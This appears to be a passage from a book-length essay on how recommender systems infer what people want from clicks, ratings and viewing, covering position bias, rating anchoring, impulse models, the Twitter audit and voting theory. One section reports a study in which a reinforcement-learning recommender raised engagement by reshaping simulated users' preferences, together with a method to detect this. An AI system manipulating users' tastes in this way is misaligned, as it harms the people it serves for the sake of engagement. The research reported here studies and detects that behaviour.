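Suppose 90% of viewers look at the top position and 30% look at the fifth. If 20% of those who look at a comedy in the top position click on it, it gets clicks from 18% of all viewers. If 40% of those who look at a thriller in fifth place click on it, it gets clicks from 12%. Ranking by clicks would keep the comedy on top, where it would continue to get more clicks partly because more people see it. Dividing each click rate by the chance that a viewer looks at that position gives 20% for the comedy and 40% for the thriller,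 which puts the thriller first.

A service can estimate the effect of position by displaying the same item in different places. If 18% of viewers click the comedy at the top and 6% click it in fifth place, a click is three times as likely at the top. The service needs only this ratio to account for position when it ranks items.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded where students looked while they used Google to answer ten questions. The first phase produced usable eye-movement data for 29 students, who looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google may have put the better result first, so in a second phase the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students. Judges who didn't know the original order decided which of the two results had the more promising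 description.

| Order of results | More promising result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The second result got a larger share of the students' clicks when it was the better one, but even then they clicked on the first more often. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people rely on the search engine to put good results first. Only 11 students produced all the clicks in the table, but none of them suspected any manipulation.

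Trust bias makes an item more attractive when it ranks higher, which complicates the position-based model. A service that measured examination with an eye tracker would wrongly attribute the extra clicks to the top item's own appeal. Moving items between positions measures the effects of trust and examination together, but only if trust multiplies every item's clicks by the same factor at a given position.

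Clicks also depend on the quality of the surrounding results. Another group of students saw Google's results in reverse order. They looked further down the list, clicked less often (0.64 times per search instead of 0.80), and chose less relevant results on average. A click therefore can't show that a result is good in absolute terms.

Comparisons between results on the same page work better. If a student skipped a result and clicked on one below it, Joachims and colleagues inferred that she preferred the lower one. In the first phase, the judges agreed with 81% of these inferences, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The order of clicks was a poor guide. The later of two clicks went to the more promising result 67% of the time in the first phase and 47% in the second, with wide margins of error. Wei and Liu's method for ranking shares, however, assumes that people click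 on the best item first.

The largest public test of position correction uses 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Hager and colleagues estimated the effect of position in several ways and found a strong bias toward the top each time. Correcting for it reliably improved predictions of clicks, but didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to experts' judgements of relevance. The corrected rankings may still have been better for users, whose standards may differ from the experts'. The model's assumptions may also be wrong. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) reports that only about 1.2% of Baidu sessions with any clicks had more than two. If people stop once they have found enough, they will leave good results unclicked even after examining them.

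### Ratings that follow the displayed score

Weighting can't help when the display changes the rating itself. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked whether recommenders influence the opinions they collect. One of their questions, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, was whether a system could make someone rate a bad film as good. When people saw a prediction that the researchers had raised or lowered, their ratings of films they remembered moved in the same direction.

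*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the experiments that followed. It defines preference pollution as an effect of a recommendation on the rating a person gives after trying the item. Raising or lowering the predicted rating shown to users by one star moves their average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Experimenters have found this effect for films, television shows, songs and jokes.

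If Joan would otherwise give the comedy three stars but sees a prediction of four, she might give it about 3.35. The service then measures an error of 0.65 stars, although its prediction was a full star too high. It also trains on the 3.35, so the mistake affects its predictions for people with similar tastes. Anyone who can tamper with the predictions can also shift the ratings.

Displayed ratings influence people's own ratings even when they have just watched the show, so faulty memory can't fully explain the effect, though someone who barely remembers a film may take the displayed number as a hint. The effect also appears when money is involved. In experiments where people named their own price for songs, raising the displayed rating by one star raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even if they had to listen to a sample first. They chose prices from 0 to 99 cents rather than star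 ratings, so they weren't just copying the number they saw.

Showing users the average of other users' ratings has a similar effect to showing them a personal prediction, and showing both has about the same effect as showing only one.

Adomavicius and colleagues describe a test of seven ways to display predictions, none of which removed the bias. Graphical displays reduced it compared with numbers, at least when people answered with numerical stars. Lists of recommended items without scores produced no detectable bias, so the simplest remedy is to hide the score until the person has rated the item. However, the score may help people decide what to watch. Researchers have also tried to calculate and remove the effect of displayed scores on old ratings. This improved predictions somewhat, but it relies on assumptions about how people react to scores, and those assumptions still need to be tested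 in experiments.

### Tastes that change

Joan's next recommendations depend on how she responded to the last ones. Over time, this feedback loop can change what she likes as well as what the service records. If the service shows her crime dramas every night, she may come to enjoy them more, and her clicks will then accurately reflect a taste that the service helped create.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before a service adopts a new recommender. They represent a person's preferences at a given time as a vector, and her engagement with an item as the product of that vector and the item's, much as in matrix factorisation. The method has three steps:

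1. Assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They use a version of Luce's formula, in which more appealing items are more likely to be chosen.
2. Train a neural network on past lists and choices. From a person's history, it estimates her current preferences, and training adjusts the estimates until the rule reproduces what people chose next.
3. Simulate the new recommender. The program generates a list, draws a choice, adds both to the history, estimates the preferences again and repeats.

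The third step forecasts how her preferences would develop, but doesn't show whether the change would be bad. Her engagement doesn't show this either, because a recommender that completely replaced her tastes would score well as long as she kept watching. Carroll and colleagues instead compare the forecast with two benchmarks they consider fairly safe. In the first, her preferences stay the same. In the second, they develop as they would if she saw random lists, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. They score the items she chooses by the preferences she would have had under each benchmark, and flag a recommender if these scores are much lower than her actual engagement.

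The researchers tested the method on simulated people, whose true preferences they could inspect. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. A second used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise engagement over time. A third did the same but was also rewarded for recommending items that suited the benchmark preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random lists |
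|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with benchmarks | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by moving people toward tastes that made them more predictable. The items they ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original preferences. Adding the benchmarks prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The benchmarks also worked when the program had to rely on the neural network's estimates, although those estimates understated the second recommender's harm.

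The experiment shows that the method can detect manipulation, but it doesn't measure how common manipulation is. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated people so that a recommender would benefit from changing their tastes. They also assumed a rule for how people choose, which would be hard to establish for real users, though the estimates were still usable when they tested a somewhat wrong rule.

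Neither benchmark defines a bad change. Suppose Joan had no interest in opera until the service recommended one, and she now loves it. Judged by her initial preferences, the operas she watches are worth little, and the same would be true if she had disliked opera and the service had worn down her resistance. Random lists allow for some change, but they also influence people, and someone who never got useful suggestions might never have discovered opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Deciding whether Joan is better off for loving opera requires a view about welfare.

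### Declared interests, recommendations and clicks in a news app

Carroll and colleagues' method needs a record of what each person saw, and a real service may not have one. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined a mobile news app's records for the six months ending in June 2026. The records included users' declared interests, the lists of articles the app recommended and 17,512 clicks.

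Declared interests predicted clicks only roughly. Of 698 users, 77% had declared an interest in the category they clicked most. When each user was matched with someone else's declared interests, the figure was still 62%, because many people choose the same popular categories. On average, the categories in both a user's declared interests and her three most-clicked categories made up 23% of all the categories in either.

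Recommendations accounted for few of the clicks, while headline sections produced 65% of all clicks. When the app had a recommendation list for the day of a click, only 11.3% of clicked articles were on it, compared with about 9.1% expected by chance from that day's recommended articles. The 11.3% may overstate the lists' influence, since the records don't show whether a user scrolled to a recommended article or clicked it before the app recommended it.

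The recommendations looked much more varied than the clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicked ones. Part of this gap arises because users had far more recommendations than clicks, and a few clicks can't cover many categories. To correct for this, Park randomly sampled as many of each user's recommendations as that user had clicks. Among the 251 users with enough data, the largest category's share was still about seven percentage points higher for clicks than for recommendations.

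Readers may have preferred a narrower range of news than the app recommended, or they may have clicked on whatever appeared in the headline sections. Park's records can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody varied what the readers saw. An experiment could do so by placing the same articles in different sections for different readers.

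## When people's behaviour differs from what they want

If a video service could correct for everything that distorts its records, it could predict what Joan would watch from any list in any order. It could predict that she will still be watching comedies at one in the morning on a weeknight. But those predictions wouldn't show whether she wants to be watching then. On the night before her interview, for example, she had meant to be asleep by eleven.

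Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that most systems that learn from human behaviour face this difficulty. The designers train a program to predict what people will do, but hope to learn about a mental state behind the behaviour, such as a preference. To infer that state, they need a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, which they can apply in reverse. The article compares this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

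The article's main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry's samples introduce her to foods she likes. But she can't resist Doritos, so she used to limit herself by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because those bags empty quickly, the pantry orders larger ones, and then more of them. She ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to. Recording more meals would help the pantry predict how fast she will finish the next bag, but it wouldn't help predict whether she will be glad she ate it.

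Tiredness, like weak self-control, can make people's behaviour differ from what they want. Programs that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' diagnoses, and radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict their diagnoses also learns from the ones they make when tired. Everyone would trust a rested radiologist's judgement over a tired one's, so a hospital could correct for tiredness if it recorded how long each radiologist had been working. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues knew of no medical program that did so. In Joan's case, it is less obvious whether to trust the plan she makes at six in the evening or the choice she makes at midnight.

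### A model of impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives one possible theory of why people's behaviour on media feeds differs from what they want. In its model, a person sees items one after another. She decides reflectively whether to open the app and whether to continue, taking into account what else she could do with her time. She also reacts impulsively to the current item alone, and if it appeals to her impulsively, she moves on to the next one before she can reflect on whether to stop.

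The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth if she spent it on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested in more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This gives two formulas for her average session:

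items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers the items she watched only on impulse. If her expected net gain is negative, she doesn't open the app.

The table gives a simplified numerical case with invented values. W is 1 throughout.

| Feed | Value per item (v) | Lasting interest (q) | Impulse (p) | Average items | Net gain |
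|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

Feed A gives Joan a value of 3 per item instead of the 1 she would get elsewhere, so two items leave her 4 better off. Feed B gives her only 0.2 more per item than she would get elsewhere, so ten items leave her 2 better off. A service that chooses the feed with the longer sessions will choose B, although A is worth twice as much to her. Joan isn't acting on impulse in either case. Feed B takes longer to give her less, as a series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough.

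Feed C is the same as feed A, except that its items trigger the impulse three times out of four. Joan now watches three extra items on average, and each lowers her net gain by 1, so it falls from 4 to 1. Feed D triggers the impulse less often than C and holds her interest for longer. Her session lengths have the same distribution in both feeds, because swapping p and q doesn't change it. The service therefore can't tell C from D by timing her sessions, although her net gain from D is seven times as large.

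The model also predicts that some heavy users will quit abruptly. If the service keeps raising p in feed A, sessions get longer until p reaches 0.8, when they average six items and her net gain is zero. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app, and her engagement drops from its peak to zero.

Engagement is a fair guide to what people want if few items trigger the impulse to keep watching and all items have roughly the same value, because longer sessions then mainly reflect longer interest. Items that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and net gain can rise together up to a point.

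Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan suggest three ways for a service to tell which situation it is in. It could ask a small sample of users after a session how satisfied they were. By the model's formulas, Joan's average net gain in feed C is highest after sessions of three items, and sessions of nine or more leave her worse off. In feed D, her average net gain keeps rising with session length. The service could also insert a break and see how many people leave, since a break interrupts impulse but not real interest. Finally, it could count how many people open the app, because longer sessions with fewer visitors are a warning sign.

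All of this assumes that the reflective process determines what Joan really wants. *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. If Joan's best evenings are the ones when she abandons her plans, some items the model counts as losses are gains.

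### Goals and errors that fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't establish what a person wants. They describe a person by a goal and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the goal into actions, and it includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any goal, some planner would produce those actions.

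Suppose Joan keeps watching when the next episode starts automatically, but goes to bed when she would have to press a button to start it. Her behaviour can be described in two ways.

| Joan's goal | How she acts on it | Autoplay on | Autoplay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| To watch more, provided it takes no effort | She always does what serves her goal best | Keeps watching | Goes to bed |
| To get enough sleep | She gives in whenever an episode starts by itself | Keeps watching | Goes to bed |

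A video service should leave autoplay on if a viewer wants to watch without effort and turn it off if she wants to sleep. The service can't tell which she wants from her viewing record, because the record is the same in both cases.

Any goal can also be replaced by its exact opposite and still fit a person's behaviour, as long as the planner is reversed too. If watching is worth 1 to Joan and going to bed is worth 0, she will watch if she picks the option with the higher number. She will also watch if watching is worth −1, going to bed is still worth 0, and she picks the option with the lower number.

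Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed Joan is about as simple as the ordinary one. Other absurd descriptions are among the simplest, such as that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, or that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A program needs almost nothing beyond her behaviour to produce these, whereas a sensible description has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation.

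These results hold for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly. The further claim that any sensible description is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Observing more behaviour wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The observer therefore has to add assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model and Luce's formula make one such assumption, that errors are random. This rules out the reversed Joan, since someone who errs at random still chooses the better option more often than the worse one. But if Joan means to sleep and gives in every night, her errors are systematic, and a program that assumes they are random will wrongly infer that she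 prefers watching.

A program can assume that a person has a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate the strength of that bias together with the person's goals. It can also treat some actions as more reliable evidence than others of what the person wants. For example, it might give more weight to Joan turning off autoplay herself in the afternoon than to what she does at midnight.

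Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could see that her estimate of her chances depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her thinking represented the cards.

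People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they could not have learned from observation alone. So inferring preferences from behaviour isn't hopeless, despite the theorem. But anyone who claims to have learned what people want purely from their clicks has also made an assumption, usually that the clicks were not mistakes.

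### The Twitter audit

Researchers can check that assumption by asking people about the posts an engagement-based system has chosen for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. One Twitter timeline ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering. Users could switch to another that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first.

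A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each participant's engagement timeline while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all these posts in random order. They reported which emotions each post's author expressed, which emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was, whether it attacked a rival group, and how it made them feel about each side.

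The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the newest-first one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much each answer varied within the newest-first timeline.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger in the post, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Sadness in the post | +0.22 |
| Anxiety in the post | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
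| Hostility towards a rival political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The newest-first timeline already reflects whom people choose to follow, so that choice alone can't explain the extra anger. Participants' own moods and politics may have influenced how they read the posts, but the results were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the posts instead.

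Engagement did carry some information about what people wanted, since participants liked the posts in the engagement timeline slightly better overall. But they preferred the political posts that the newest-first timeline would have shown them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement timeline made people spend more time on the site, so its advantage over the newest-first timeline was clearer when judged by time spent than by what users said.

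Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, using the ten posts each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking posts by what people say they want may therefore show them fewer views they disagree with.

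The researchers could partly avoid this by favouring posts that didn't attack a rival group when a user had given several posts the same answer. This greatly reduced hostile posts without increasing the share from the reader's own side, but it made the order depend on the researchers' values as well as the users'. The simulation had only twenty posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so it can't show what would happen if a service ranked its whole supply of posts this way. That supply may include polite posts from the other side that people would welcome.

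Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook which found that the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for White users, and posts by White friends lower for Black users, even after the auditors accounted for how interested users were in the posts. In India it did the same with Hindu and Muslim friends. When asked, users valued posts from both groups about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this bias, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase it. Following users' stated preferences would therefore have brought these groups closer together. But Milli and colleagues suggest that people may avoid political opponents deliberately, not just on impulse. If so, a system that follows reflective preferences will also separate political opponents.

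The Twitter participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and all of them were willing to install a browser extension. They also considered every post in turn, whereas people who scroll skip many posts. The audit covered about two weeks, so it can't show whether the posts had lasting effects on what people wanted or believed.

### What has changed since 2023

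The system described in the audit has since changed. Twitter became X in July 2023, and in 2025 X published a major update to its recommendation code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the updated code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, working back from the finished timeline to trace each decision to the code and data behind it. X still ranks about 1,700 posts by predicted engagement for each timeline, but its language model, Grok, now also labels posts and helps with moderation and ranking.

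The published code depends in 13 places on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts are among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders can see that X predicts engagement, but they can't run the system to find out whether it still favours angry posts. They also can't tell from the code whether users want what X selects, and would have to ask users again to find out.

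*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) used surveys and interviews from late 2024 to ask 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 about an imitation feed. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They then put together a feed for an imaginary person with given values. These feeds used more reliable sources than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants judged them more satisfying.

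The researchers had participants choose for someone else to give them less reason to make themselves look good. This also removes temptation, because it is easier to choose serious news for an imaginary person than to read it yourself after work. The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. Neither this study nor the code audit can show whether the 2023 findings still hold for X today.

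### The case for behavioural data

Many engineers would still rather use what people do than what they say. Behavioural data are plentiful and predict later behaviour well, and recommendations based on them usually get a better response. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) quotes Xavier Amatriain, who had worked at Netflix, as saying that implicit signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones.

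Behaviour is also less likely than a survey answer to reflect who people wish they were. Someone who says in a survey that she wants more documentaries may be describing the person she would like to be. She gives up nothing by saying so, whereas if she spends her evenings on comedies, she gives up time she could have spent on documentaries. *Recognising the importance of preference change* adds that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. But behaviour can be tactical too, since some users click, or avoid clicking, to train their feeds.

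Ekstrand and Willemsen accept much of this and want to keep behavioural data and live experiments, but they object to ignoring what people say whenever it conflicts with what they do. A person who says one thing and does another may not understand her own desires, in which case her behaviour is the better guide. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour will reinforce it. They cite a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix said that the company's main measure, whether people watch, can't distinguish between people who get value from the service and people who are addicted to it.

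Better predictions can't show which explanation is right, because both can predict the same viewing. The difference matters most when people use a system to change their habits. A recipe service that learns from past meals will keep suggesting fried food to someone who joined to eat more healthily. Researchers have built a recommender for saving energy that ranks measures by difficulty, from switching off lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests those that suit a person's ability. Such a system uses a person's behaviour to judge what she can manage next, but she sets the goal.

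*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that accurate predictions of behaviour can be misleading. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A program that tries to predict behaviour as accurately as possible will therefore learn mostly about these reactions. This is a plausible explanation for the angry political posts on Twitter, but the paper offers a theory without new measurements. The theory also fits less well with the finding that users slightly preferred the engagement timeline overall.

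The case for relying on behavioural data is stronger when people have no particular wish to act differently, as when they choose background music, than when they repeatedly break their own plans, as Joan does. In cases like Joan's, people's stated wishes contain information that their behaviour lacks, although how well a service can use it depends on how it asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), for instance, participants preferred feeds built from an interview 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time.

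### Inferring motives from a screen

Some researchers now try to infer the reasons for people's behaviour without asking them. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the inversion problem. Suppose a student has a chatbot do her homework. A program that uses only this act will infer that she wants her homework done. But if it also has data on her overdue assignments, crowded calendar and questions about how to get into research, it might infer that she wants to learn the subject and has taken on too much. It could then offer to set aside time for her to study.

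One program takes screenshots while a person uses a computer, and a language model writes short descriptions of what they are doing. Another model looks for groups of descriptions that conflict or form a pattern, and suggests a motive for each group. The same description can support several motives. The program does this for each day, then repeats the process with the motives it found on different days, which helps separate lasting motives from passing ones.

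Nine people rated 174 statements about themselves on scales from −3 to 3. Half the statements came from this program and half from an earlier one that mostly reports facts. This program's statements scored much higher for revealing something important about who the person was (1.17 against −0.37). They scored somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though that difference could be due to chance.

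In a second test, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI assistant proposed to take for them. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, and actions based only on facts about the task scored 3.84. Both kinds were equally useful for the task itself. The ratings show that people recognised themselves in the descriptions and liked the suggestions, but not that the motives were correct. People can also find a false explanation of their behaviour convincing, particularly if it is new to them.

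The program makes the kind of mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so it can supply the missing assumptions about what counts as an error. But those assumptions may not suit the person it is describing. The program described the time one participant spent cooking with friends as being in harmful tension with his research. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem, then decided that cooking and research did compete for his time, but that he was happy with how he divided it.

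## Combining many users' ratings, and rating to influence the result

Even a service that knew exactly what Joan wanted would have to combine her preferences with everyone else's. A chart of the week's best films, a seller's score and a reward model for a chatbot all reduce many people's signals to one ranking, even where those people disagree. People who know their signals affect the ranking also have a reason to send dishonest ones.

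### Three ways to make one list

Suppose Joan, Priya and Leo rate three films.

| | *Alien* | *Casablanca* | *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Priya | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Leo | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

Majority comparison ranks one film above another if more people prefer it. Joan and Leo prefer *Alien* to *Casablanca*, Joan and Priya prefer *Casablanca* to *Titanic*, and Priya and Leo prefer *Titanic* to *Alien*. The majorities form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. Whichever film the service puts first, two of the three people prefer the same other film. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

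The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, gives a film one point each time a person ranks another film below it. Here all three films tie with three points, but *Casablanca* has the highest average rating.

Each method discards some of the information in the ratings. Majority comparison ignores how far apart two films are in each person's ranking. The Borda count uses their positions but treats every step down a ranking as equal. The average uses the size of the gaps between star ratings, which are comparable only if people use the stars in the same way. None of the resulting lists shows individual ratings, such as Leo's two stars for *Casablanca*.

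A recommender can avoid some of these conflicts by giving each person a separate list. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* points out that, with a fixed catalogue and perfect information about everyone's tastes, a system could match each person to the best item without considering anyone else. Conflicts return when the system influences what creators make, because persuading a film-maker to serve one audience can leave another with less. A system that maximises total enjoyment then lets large gains for some people outweigh losses for others.

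### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure for combining rankings could avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he set:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
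- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how each person orders x and y.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and two people. Majority comparison violates social ordering, and the Borda count violates independence. (Luce's assumption about one person's choices has the same name as Arrow's last condition but is a different requirement.)

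Arrow's theorem covers only methods that take rankings as input, so ratings offer a way around it. Averaging ratings violates independence as Arrow stated it. If Joan lowered *Casablanca* from 4 to 1, nobody's order of *Alien* and *Casablanca* would change, but *Alien* would move ahead, with an average of 3 to 2.67. Averaging satisfies a similar condition for ratings, since the order of two films depends only on the ratings of those two.

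But averaging assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. If Joan rates *Alien* one star above *Casablanca*, anyone who rates *Casablanca* one star above *Alien* exactly offsets her preference. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Using medians assumes only that Joan's 4 and Priya's 4 express the same level of approval. Even this assumption fails if people adjust their ratings to the films on offer. Someone who always gives the best film five stars and the worst one star may change her rating of *Casablanca* when the service adds a terrible film, so independence fails again.

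### How pooling can override a majority

Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so majority comparison puts A first. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, which produces these averages per person:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although most people prefer A. The Borda count also violates independence. If the 40% moved A from last place to second, A would win by 1.6 to 1.4, even though nobody had changed which of the two they prefer.

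Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons also puts B first, provided each pair is compared equally often. With C's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three proportions wrong because it treats disagreement between two groups as noise around one shared set of scores. When each pair is compared equally often, the order of the scores depends only on each option's total wins, and B has the most because it always beats C. More comparisons in the same proportions would not change the result, but asking about some pairs more often than others could change which option wins. If the program asked about A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other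 pairs, A would come first.

It isn't obvious that A should win, because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute over such cases to Borda and Condorcet, and finds good arguments on both sides. A developer who fits a single Bradley–Terry model to evenly sampled pairs has sided with Borda, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

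*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this in general. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering, their mood or the instructions they received. The paper defines an option's Borda count as its average chance of beating an option drawn at random. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model flexible enough to give each option any score, and a penalty that keeps the scores finite. Under these conditions, the model ranks options exactly by Borda count.

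In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of value because the information distracts them, while each low-income user gains 10. Showing the information to everyone adds an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the model learns to omit it.

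The Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently. This is plausible when the variation comes from careless answers, but not when the options affect groups differently. The two rankings can differ even if the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. In the example with A, B and C, A could have by far the highest average utility if the 60% care about it intensely, and the pooled model would still rank B above it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone, since they don't record how much anyone cares.

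They propose estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single score. When the range is wide, hidden context may matter for that option, so developers can look at it more closely. Developers still have to decide whose preferences should count for more. Giving extra weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

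### When an honest ranking is the best strategy

Once a signal affects an outcome, people can use it to influence the result as well as to report what they think. Lecture notes by Shah and Micha give an example with the Borda count. Two voters rank four options b, a, c, d, and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. The four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so b beats a by 8 to 7. If the third voter instead puts b last, reporting a, c, d, b without having changed her mind about it, b drops to 6 points and her favorite, a, wins. The computer scientist Nisarg Shah quotes Borda's reply to this problem: "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

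Other voting rules have the same weakness. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more options, no rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance can have all of these properties:

- It is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.
- Every option can win under some set of rankings.
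- No voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

Dictatorships and rules that always pick the same option are strategyproof but useless. The theorem doesn't show that manipulation is common or easy. To manipulate the result, a voter usually needs a good idea of how the others will vote.

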